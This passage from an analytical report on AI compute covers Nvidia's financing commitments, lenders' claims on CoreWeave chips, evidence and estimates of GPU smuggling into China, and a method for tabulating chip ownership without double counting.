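| Residual-value support from Nvidia | Optional for Nvidia, limited, and only for part of some projects |

Residual-value support is a promise to cover part of the loss if an asset is later worth less than an agreed amount. A simple version works like this:

*payment = share covered × (agreed value − actual value)*

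The supplier pays nothing if the actual value is at or above the agreed value. In the leasing example, suppose Nvidia agrees to cover half of any shortfall below $2 billion after five years.

| Value of the GPUs after five years | Nvidia pays | Investors' profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5bn | Nothing | $2.5bn |
| $2.0bn | Nothing | $2.0bn |
| $1.0bn | $0.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Nothing | $1.0bn | $1.0bn |

The investors make some profit even if the GPUs become worthless, and Nvidia can lose at most 10% of the original price. The vehicle keeps title throughout, and paying gives Nvidia no right to the chips.

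According to ABC Color, Nvidia's guarantees require it to pay only if a partner defaults. Under residual-value support, Nvidia could owe money even if the AI company paid all its rent on time.

Recent rental prices suggest that the promise would currently cost little to keep. Observer reports that Colette Kress, now also Nvidia's interim chief executive, said customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. She also said that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Nvidia chose these examples itself, and rents agreed during a shortage are weak evidence of resale values in 2031.

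If demand fell, Nvidia would probably owe residual-value payments on many projects at once while also selling fewer new chips. Better chips from Nvidia could also lower the value of old ones. Kress said in November that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" future commitments and that land, power and buildings would be a priority in new financing, so residual-value support for chips may remain a small part of what it offers.

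### Capacity that Nvidia rents back

Nvidia also pays cloud companies for computing for its own work, which includes developing software for self-driving vehicles and AI models such as its Nemotron language models. Epoch AI isn't aware of any large fleet of GPUs that Nvidia owns for this work, but knows that Nvidia uses neoclouds for at least some of it. Nvidia's own cloud service reportedly runs on capacity rented from Oracle and neoclouds.

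| Date | Nvidia's cloud service commitments |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | $12.6bn |
| October 2025 | $26.0bn |
| January 2026 | $27.0bn |
| July 2026 | $29bn |
| October 2026 | $28bn |

The 2025 figures come from results that Boardroom Alpha reproduces, and the January figure from Nvidia's commentary for that quarter. The commitments more than doubled in the three months to October 2025 and have changed little since.

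These totals cover several years of spending. Of July's $29 billion total, $3 billion was due in the remaining half of the fiscal year, an annual rate of about $6 billion. That would be enough to rent about 340,000 H100e at $2 per H100e-hour, or about 150,000 at $4.50, the price Google appears to be paying SpaceX. Even the lower figure would make Nvidia a substantial user of AI compute, though Nvidia is not among the five developers in Epoch AI's user estimates.

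Nvidia enters a rent-back agreement because it wants the capacity. Under a capacity backstop, it pays only for what the cloud company can't rent to others. An analyst should therefore normally count Nvidia as the user of capacity it rents back, although it can also use backstop capacity for its own research.

A supplier can rent back chips it sold and still count the original sale, but accountants have to check the terms. If Nvidia leases back the same GPUs on terms that give it most of their remaining value, the deal may count as a loan instead of a sale. Buying a general cloud service is less of a problem because the cloud company can choose which machines to use. If Nvidia pays more than the market price for the service, it has to deduct the excess from its chip revenue, as it should when it overpays for a customer's shares.

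The timing still helps Nvidia's reported profit, because Nvidia records the revenue from a $50,000 GPU on delivery but spreads the cost of renting one back over years of research spending. At $3 an hour, the rent would add up to the GPU's price in just under two years.

When Nvidia rents back GPUs it has sold, the number sold doesn't change and the cloud company still owns them. Data centres that Nvidia leases for itself may be a bigger problem for the estimate. In July it had $25 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for designing and testing its own products. If Nvidia fills those buildings with GPUs that it never sells, a chip count based on revenue will omit them.

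Those leases are easy to confuse with rented computing because later reports combine the two. Observer gives a total of $102 billion in October, with $28 billion for cloud services and $74 billion for leases that had not started. The July total was $74 billion, the same as October's figure for leases alone, but it included the $29 billion of cloud services and $20 billion of leases that Nvidia expected to pass on to other companies. An analyst who treated the whole $102 billion as computing that Nvidia rents for research would overstate that computing by a factor of almost four.

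### Finding lenders' claims on CoreWeave's chips

CoreWeave's loan of up to $8.5 billion shows how an outsider can find out which lenders have a claim on a company's chips.

The search starts with the company's filings to the US securities regulator. A listed company generally has four business days to report a major new loan agreement. In its filing, CoreWeave names the borrowing subsidiary and the two banks acting for the lenders. The borrower's name is the most useful detail, because the chips and the debt may both be in the subsidiary instead of the parent company.

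If the company publishes the credit agreement, several clauses help to establish who controls the chips:

- The definition of *collateral* lists what the lenders can claim, such as servers, bank accounts, customer contracts and shares in the borrower.
- The conditions for drawing money show whether the borrower has to install chips or sign customers before it receives the full amount.
- The rules on *disposals* limit when the borrower can sell or move the chips.
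- The *events of default* set out what allows the lenders to act, which can include losing a major customer as well as missing a payment.

A lender in the United States usually files a short public notice, called a UCC-1 financing statement, to protect its claim against the borrower's other creditors. It files the notice in the register of the state where the borrower was formed, which may not be the state where the data centre is. A search for "CoreWeave" alone could miss the notice, because the register lists it under the borrowing subsidiary's exact legal name.

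The notice lists the borrower and the lender or its agent, and describes the collateral. The notice for the $8.5 billion loan probably lists U.S. Bank, the collateral agent, rather than the investors who funded it. The collateral description may be as vague as "all assets", and the notice normally omits the loan size and the number of GPUs.

A notice does not prove that money is owed. A lender can file one before making the loan, and it can stay on the register after the borrower has repaid. It normally lapses after five years unless the lender renews it. Companies that lease out equipment also often file notices as a precaution, so a notice that calls the parties "lessor" and "lessee" may mean that the company using the chips doesn't own them.

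The loan's maximum size gives only a rough idea of how many chips it finances. $8.5 billion would buy 170,000 GPUs at $50,000 each, about a third of what CoreWeave had installed at the end of 2025. But CoreWeave may not have drawn the full amount, and it can use some of the money for other costs of serving the customer. If it also paid for part of the equipment with its own money, the lenders' claim could cover more than 170,000 GPUs.

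### What a default would change

A missed payment usually allows the lenders to stop lending, take control of the cash coming in and demand early repayment, but it doesn't transfer the chips to them. CoreWeave's subsidiary would still own the GPUs, and Meta, the customer behind the loan, could still be using them.

| Stage | Owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary misses a payment | The subsidiary | CoreWeave | Meta |
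| The lenders take over the subsidiary | The subsidiary, now under the lenders' control | CoreWeave or a replacement | Meta, if its contract continues |
| The lenders sell the GPUs separately | The new buyer | The new buyer or a company it hires | The new buyer or its customers |

The lenders can take over the subsidiary only if CoreWeave pledged its shares in it, which is common in loans of this kind. They would probably prefer this to selling the GPUs, because the subsidiary could keep its contract with Meta and continue collecting payments. The subsidiary would still legally own the chips, so an ownership table might not change even though CoreWeave had lost control of the subsidiary.

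A bankruptcy could delay all of this, because if the subsidiary filed in the United States, the lenders would generally need the court's permission before they could seize the GPUs. Putting chips in a separate company is partly meant to keep them out of the parent's bankruptcy, but the separation is less complete in practice when the parent also runs the machines. If CoreWeave failed, the subsidiary might have working GPUs and a paying customer but no staff to run the data centre.

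If the lenders sold the GPUs separately, the buyer could move them to another site, or to another country if export rules allowed it. Nvidia's accounts would not record that sale, because Nvidia booked its revenue when it delivered the chips.

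## Following chips across borders

Nvidia's accounts also break down revenue by country, but the country listed is often not where the chips are. For example, an American cloud company might buy GPUs through its Singapore office and have Nvidia deliver them to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds the racks and ships them to a data centre in Malaysia.

| Question | Country in the example | Record that gives the answer |
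|---|---|---|
| Where did the invoice go? | Singapore | Supplier's revenue by billing address |
| Where does the customer have its headquarters? | United States | Supplier's revenue by headquarters |
| Where did the supplier deliver the chips? | Taiwan | Shipping papers and customs entries |
| Where do the chips run? | Malaysia | The operator's records, a later customs entry or an inspection |

Nvidia used to report revenue by billing address, and on that basis Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue in fiscal 2025. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. Using the billing figure to estimate chips sent to Singapore would have overstated them at least ninefold. In August 2025 Nvidia added that over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue it billed to Singapore was for US-based customers. That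 doesn't show where the chips are, because American companies run data centres in many countries.

The fiscal 2026 accounts instead give revenue by customer headquarters, so hardware that a Taiwanese company buys for an American or European end customer is counted under Taiwan. Taiwan-based customers accounted for $42.3 billion. If nearly all of that came from data-centre products, Nvidia's estimate that 76% belonged to American and European end customers means that about $32 billion of hardware passed through Taiwanese companies.

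Nvidia's $19.7 billion in revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong is a poor measure of how many AI chips are in China. Sales of the H20, the chip made for China, came to about $4.6 billion in the same year. The rest may include gaming cards, networking equipment and parts for server makers that sell to other countries.

### What governments can see

Researchers have to make do with trade totals, some shipment data and court filings. Governments can demand the underlying records.

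| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The government allowed a sale to a declared buyer, for a declared use | Whether the chips stayed with that buyer |
| Customs entry | Someone declared goods of a certain type, value and destination | Whether the declaration was true, and often which chips the goods contained |
| Supplier's customer records | Which machines the supplier sold, and to whom | What the buyer did with them |
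| Bank records | Who paid | Where the chips are |
| End-use check | What inspectors saw at one site on one day | Other sites and later dates |

Investigators learn most by comparing these records. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people over exports by ALX Solutions, a California company. Its export records listed freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients of at least 21 shipments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling*, prosecutors alleged that ALX received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, but none from the companies it was supposedly selling to.

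Customs officers can also inspect shipments directly. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Later that year, Malaysia began requiring permits to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or send them through the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that in June 2026 customs officers at the city's main airport seized 72 AI servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components". Malaysian customs seized another 30 servers in October. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials suspect the same syndicate was behind both shipments and have not named the final destination.

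If each server held eight GPUs, a common design, the two seizures totaled 816 GPUs. That is about one day of smuggling into China at the 2025 rate estimated in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

Inspections are stronger evidence than paperwork, but only if inspectors do more than count cabinets, since they could mistake an empty case for a server. Matching serial numbers with the supplier's list is better, and so is checking electricity use. If a company says it is running 10,000 B200s at a site, the computing equipment should be able to draw about 21 megawatts. Even then, the owner can move the machines after the inspectors leave.

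These records contain little information about how chips are used once they are in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

### Clues in trade statistics

Public trade statistics group AI servers with other computers. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, so the increase could reflect chips that stayed there, chips that were shipped to other countries, or both.

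Differences between two countries' records of the same trade can suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such chips would plausibly appear only in China's figures, because selling them is legal inside China and importers there have less reason to hide them.

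If the missing $3.2 billion was all spent on Blackwell racks at $50,000 per GPU, it bought 64,000 GPUs, or about 160,000 H100e. If it was all spent on H100 servers at $35,000 per GPU, it bought about 91,000 H100e. But part of the gap may only reflect differences in how the two countries record trade. For example, China may record servers made in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore as imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia records them as exports to Singapore.

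C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched for individual shipments instead. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records, so its total is much more reliable than the trade gap but certainly misses most of the traffic.

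Customs records can also show roughly where the world's chips are. Epoch AI uses them, along with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is only coincidentally close to the 71% of compute that the five hyperscalers own, since it measures location rather than ownership and the hyperscalers have many data centres abroad.

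### Rules on sales to China and on chip location

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and extended the restrictions a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would approve sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The rule that followed in January 2026 lets exporters apply for licences for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not for Blackwell chips. Applicants must certify that the exports won't reduce the supply of chips to US customers. IFP, a think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. That would be about 1 million H100e, two and a half times what Epoch AI estimates China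 has officially bought from Nvidia since 2022. However, Nvidia had shipped none of these chips by late January 2026.

Some US lawmakers want to require location-tracking technology in advanced chips and give Congress more power to review exports to rival countries, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. These measures were still proposals in spring 2026, and the defence bill due to carry three chip bills had not passed by early December.

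One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key so that no other machine can reply for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

*maximum distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

If a chip that should be in southern Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

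A fast reply can rule out China, but a slow one doesn't prove diversion, because network congestion can also cause delay. The test can't locate a chip that never replies, or show who owns or uses a chip.

### China's official purchases

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to comply with export controls on China, and nearly all of them went to Chinese customers. This makes China's official purchases easier to estimate than those of most other countries.

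Epoch AI estimates that the H20 brought in about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue from February 2024 to April 2025. Dividing revenue by the average price and multiplying by 0.15 H100e per chip gives the following totals.

| Period | H20 revenue | Price | H20s | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $13.3bn | $12,200 | 1.09 million | 160,000 |
| February to April 2025 | $4.6bn | $11,400 | 0.40 million | 60,000 |
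| Total | $17.9bn | | 1.49 million | 220,000 |

Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 from late 2022 until the United States banned their export in October 2023. Nvidia never published revenue for these chips, so Epoch AI estimates it from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was about 19% in that period. Epoch AI also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the first export controls.

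Epoch AI's median for all official Nvidia compute in China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, which leaves roughly 180,000 for these older chips. An error in the split between the A800 and H800 would have a limited effect because the two provide similar compute per dollar. A billion dollars buys about 33,000 H800s at $30,000 each, equivalent to 33,000 H100e. It buys about 83,000 A800s at $12,000 each, equivalent to 26,000 H100e at 0.315 H100e per chip.

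The assumption that these models all went to China has at least one known exception. Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which would be around 44,000 chips but fewer than 7,000 H100 equivalents.

Chip revenue will be a less reliable guide to China's compute if Nvidia sells many H200s there. American and European companies buy the same chip, so H200 revenue alone would not show how many went to Chinese customers. Analysts would need Nvidia to report those sales separately or the US government to publish the quantities it licensed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute, at least by peak arithmetic performance.

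### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors announced that they had charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips into China. The three are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; the head of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. The chips allegedly went through a company in South-East Asia that was the buyer of record for $2.5 billion of servers.

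The prosecutors' case relies partly on comparing what that company bought with what it could use. The indictment says that the company "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers, and that most of them went to China. Prosecutors also allege that the group used thousands of dummy servers to make it look as if the real ones were still in the warehouse.

The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that orders from the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025.

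The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to the intermediary, and prosecutors have not specified how much of it reached China. They give a definite figure only for April and May 2025, when they say about $510 million of servers arrived there. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e), half of them B200s. With the same mix of chips, $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e.

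Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty at first, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. The third defendant was then still at large, and the judge had set the trial for 2 November 2026.

Sun has since changed his plea to guilty on four counts, according to a court filing of 9 October reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Three were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The fourth was obstruction of justice, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026).

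His guilty plea is much stronger evidence of a smuggling scheme than the indictment alone, but it does not establish Liaw's guilt or how many chips reached China. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw still denied the charges at the time of the plea. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia, and Supermicro says it is cooperating.

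### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. Bloomberg reported that between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites.

The estimate that many chips went missing is based on the difference of 50,000 GPUs, which is 37% of the imports. By comparison, CoreWeave had probably installed all but about 6% of its GPUs at the end of 2025.

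A gap that large is suspicious, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Some of the GPUs could have been in storage, on their way to a data centre or at a site that Nvidia had not yet catalogued. Megaspeed could also have sold some of them legally.

In a joint statement in mid-November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company on site. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges.

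The "no sell" list may not have stopped deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments. If both accounts are right, an analyst who assumed Megaspeed bought nothing from June 2025 onwards would undercount its purchases.

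In a separate investigation, Singapore police found too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but gave her a warning for understating her involvement, according to NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024'*. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*.

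Ownership records have not shown where the GPUs are. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but even a proven tie would not establish the GPUs' location, because a Chinese-owned company can run a data centre in Malaysia.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody reported

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers 2024 and 2025. Gregory Allen, a think-tank researcher, told Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. His industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024.

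Epoch AI makes two estimates and combines them. One starts with chips that allegedly left legal supply chains, and the other with sellers in China. The first has this structure:

*smuggled compute = alleged diversion × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light*

Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e, and nearly 90% of that comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

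| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Epoch AI then reduces this total because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero. It also assumes that the reporting as a whole is about 80% accurate.

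Suppose, as a simplification, that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China. After the 80% correction, the total is about 153,000 H100e. The final estimate then depends on how much of the smuggling came to light, which is why its range is so wide.

| Share that came to light | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
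| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 for this side of the estimate, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone would produce nearly all of that range.

Direct evidence for the detection rate is scarce. Epoch AI's central value is 25%, partly because researchers have found detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Its report gives two different upper limits, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

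Using one detection rate for every case may also make the estimate too high. A scheme worth $2.5 billion is easier to notice than one involving a few servers. If investigators have found most of the largest schemes, the undetected ones are mainly small, and multiplying the Supermicro total by four would count large schemes that don't exist.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, so the total would be about 146,000. Its full model gives 169,000.

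The estimate from the sellers' side is even more uncertain, because both ranges extend to very large sales. Its median for the two years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. This gives a median of 660,000 H100e and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. That is reasonable if the estimates have independent errors, but they share some cases and rely on much of the same journalism. The true uncertainty is probably closer to the range of the separate estimates, from about 180,000 to 2.3 million.

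The median estimate of smuggled compute would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. If it is right, China had smuggled in more Nvidia compute than it had officially bought. At the lower end of the published range, official purchases would still be larger, at 400,000 H100e compared with 290,000 H100e smuggled.

### The earlier estimates

Much of this method comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who estimated chip smuggling in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000.

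Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS 2025). Among listings that gave stock levels, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for separate cards about 400. Taken literally, the listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers could have advertised the same chips, or chips they did not have, and sellers who dealt only with known customers would not appear.

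A later estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to 2025.

| Estimate (medians) | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | uses CNAS | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes a larger share of the chips were newer models. For 2024, it thinks about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate, where the rest were older A100s. For 2025, it assumes about half were Blackwells.

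The three estimates give similar chip counts, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers and their sales largely from CNAS. If sellers exaggerated their business to journalists, all three estimates would be too high.

### One diverted chip, two entries

Nvidia counts a chip as sold whether or not someone later smuggles it, so smuggling changes who holds the chip but not the number sold. If a cloud company in Singapore buys one B200 and the chip ends up with a buyer in China, 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e) move from the company's holdings to the buyer's.

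| Entry in the ownership table | If the chip stays in Singapore | If it reaches China |
|---|---|---|
| Other owners | 2.53 H100e | 0 |
| Chinese buyers of smuggled chips | 0 | 2.53 H100e |
| World total | 2.53 H100e | 2.53 H100e |

Adding a chip to China's total without subtracting it from "Other" counts it twice. At Epoch AI's median estimate, that mistake would add 660,000 H100e to the world total.

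Epoch AI subtracts all smuggled chips from "Other", on the stated assumption that none of the chips Nvidia attributed to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI were diverted to China. The known cases support this, since most involve server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. The hyperscalers also have large data centres to fill, and their capital expenditure is consistent with their estimated purchases, though neither fact rules out a diversion of a few thousand chips.

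If the assumption were wrong for one B200, the entry for China would still be right. But the table would overstate the holdings of a company such as Microsoft by 2.53 H100e and understate "Other" by the same amount.

If customs officers seize a chip in transit, the estimate should subtract it from the original buyer's entry without adding it to China's. The estimate should still count a chip under the original buyer if it stays in Malaysia and a Chinese company rents it.

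## Combining the records without double counting

A single GPU can appear in Nvidia's revenue, a neocloud's power capacity, a developer's cloud bill and a lender's collateral, so adding those records together counts it four times. To avoid this, the combined table has a row for each batch of chips rather than each company, and lists the companies in columns by role.

A batch is a group of chips for which every column has the same entry. Each row gives the number of chips once, followed by the buyer of record, owner, operator, user, lender, guarantor, country, date and evidence. An analyst can build the table like this:

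1. Choose a date and start with one row for all the chips that suppliers had sold by then, with every other column marked "unknown".
2. When there is evidence of who owns some of the chips, give them a new row and subtract them from the unknown row.
3. Split a row if its owner has rented out, pledged or moved only part of the batch.
4. Write "none" under lender or guarantor only if a document shows that there isn't one. Otherwise write "unknown".
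5. Check that every column still adds up to the original total.

If five banks share a loan, they get one joint entry, because listing the batch under each bank would count its chips five times. Joint owners also get one joint entry, unless the size of each stake is public.

### A world of one million chips

Suppose the world has 1,000,000 identical chips. Cloud company A owns half of them, and laboratory L owns none. The other owners are neocloud N, a financing vehicle and a group of smaller companies. N rents some of its chips to A, which rents them on to L. N rents others back to the company that made them.

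| Batch | Chips | Owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | A | A | A |
| 2 | 300,000 | A | A | L |
| 3 | 150,000 | N | N | L, renting through A |
| 4 | 50,000 | N | N | Chip supplier |
| 5 | 200,000 | Vehicle | Unknown | L |
| 6 | 100,000 | Others | Others | Others |

A could truthfully tell investors that it has 650,000 chips, because it owns 500,000 and rents 150,000 from N. L could also claim 650,000. Adding up every such claim gives almost twice as many chips as exist.

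| Company | Capacity it can claim | Owns | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 650,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| L | 650,000 | 0 | 650,000 |
| N | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Vehicle | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Chip supplier | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Others | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,850,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The extra 850,000 arises because the claims include batches 2, 4 and 5 twice, which adds 550,000, and batch 3 three times, which adds 300,000.

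Real evidence is seldom this exact. Suppose A says only that it rents L between 200,000 and 300,000 of its own chips, and nobody knows who uses the rest of batch 2. L then uses between 550,000 and 650,000 chips, and the unknown entry is between zero and 100,000. Each chip added to L's entry must be subtracted from the unknown entry, so taking the upper end of both ranges would give a total of 1.1 million chips when only one million exist.

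The combined table should also separate "unknown" from "other". Epoch AI's ownership charts use "Other" both for chips whose owners it can't identify and for chips held by smaller owners such as Tesla, whose holdings it has estimated with confidence. That is fine for a chart, but the combined table should give Tesla its own row, so that the "unknown" row includes only chips whose owners haven't been identified.

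### Matching subsidiaries and vehicles to parents

The owner column should give the exact legal name used in the document, with the parent company beside it. An analyst can use the legal name to find loan notices and the parent's name to add up a group's holdings.

A parent is a company that controls another, usually by holding a majority of its votes. Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), but a minority stake of that size doesn't let a shareholder decide what OpenAI runs, so assigning 27% of OpenAI's compute to Microsoft would be wrong.

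Parent companies also change. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so a table for the end of 2026 should list its chips under SpaceX, while a table for an earlier date should use xAI's parent at the time. Epoch AI still lists the chips under xAI because it presumes the subsidiary runs fairly independently. Either label works, but a table with separate entries for xAI and SpaceX could count the Colossus chips twice.

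How far to merge names depends on the question. Google, Alphabet and DeepMind can be one entry in a table of owners, but merging them in the user column would hide how much compute DeepMind has.

The best evidence of a financing vehicle's parent is another company's accounts. If a company consolidates the vehicle, the analyst records that company as the parent. If no company is known to consolidate it, the vehicle keeps its own entry and its parent is listed as "unknown". The analyst shouldn't assign the vehicle's chips to the tenant just because the tenant uses all of them, since the user column already records that.

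### Filling the table for Abilene

Crusoe has been putting up eight data-centre buildings in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI. The campus is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. An analyst could have filled in most of the columns from press reports in May 2025, before Oracle had delivered any of the chips.

| Column | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
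| Chips | 400,000 planned | About 300,000 delivered, and up to 100,000 more |
| Buyer of record | Oracle, according to the press | Oracle, or a server maker that supplies it |
| Owner | Oracle, on delivery | Oracle |
| Operator | Oracle for the chips, Crusoe for the buildings | No change |
| User | OpenAI, once the chips are running | OpenAI |
| Lender | JPMorgan for the buildings, unknown for the chips | JPMorgan unless repaid; for the chips, Oracle's general lenders and perhaps its suppliers |
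| Guarantor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Country | United States | United States |
| Date | 23 May 2025 | 10 September for six buildings, 1 November for two |
| Evidence | Anonymous sources in the press | Oracle's statement for six buildings, an estimate for two |

The newer chip count comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which puts the whole campus at 1,019,000 H100e and 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power. On 10 September an Oracle executive said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. That is about 764,000 H100e.

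The safest entry for 1 November is a range of 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100e, with the last two buildings in a separate row, because they may not have been running by then. Epoch AI thought that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and assumed it would also take seven months from that stage to start running. But Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months after the September image, which would put Building 8's start in late November. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), dated 24 November, also describes the campus as almost ready.

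For the site itself, RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI’s Stargate DC in Texas* describes a $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-centre investor. The size of each partner's stake isn't public. Oracle has a 15-year lease on the site.

JPMorgan belongs in the lender column only with a note that it financed the buildings. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* quotes press reports that the bank provided most of the debt through two loans totalling $9.6 billion, while Crusoe and Blue Owl contributed about $5 billion in cash. Gardizy's *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center* reports that the larger loan went to the firms building the campus. If Oracle owns the chips outright, a lender to those firms would normally have no claim on the chips.

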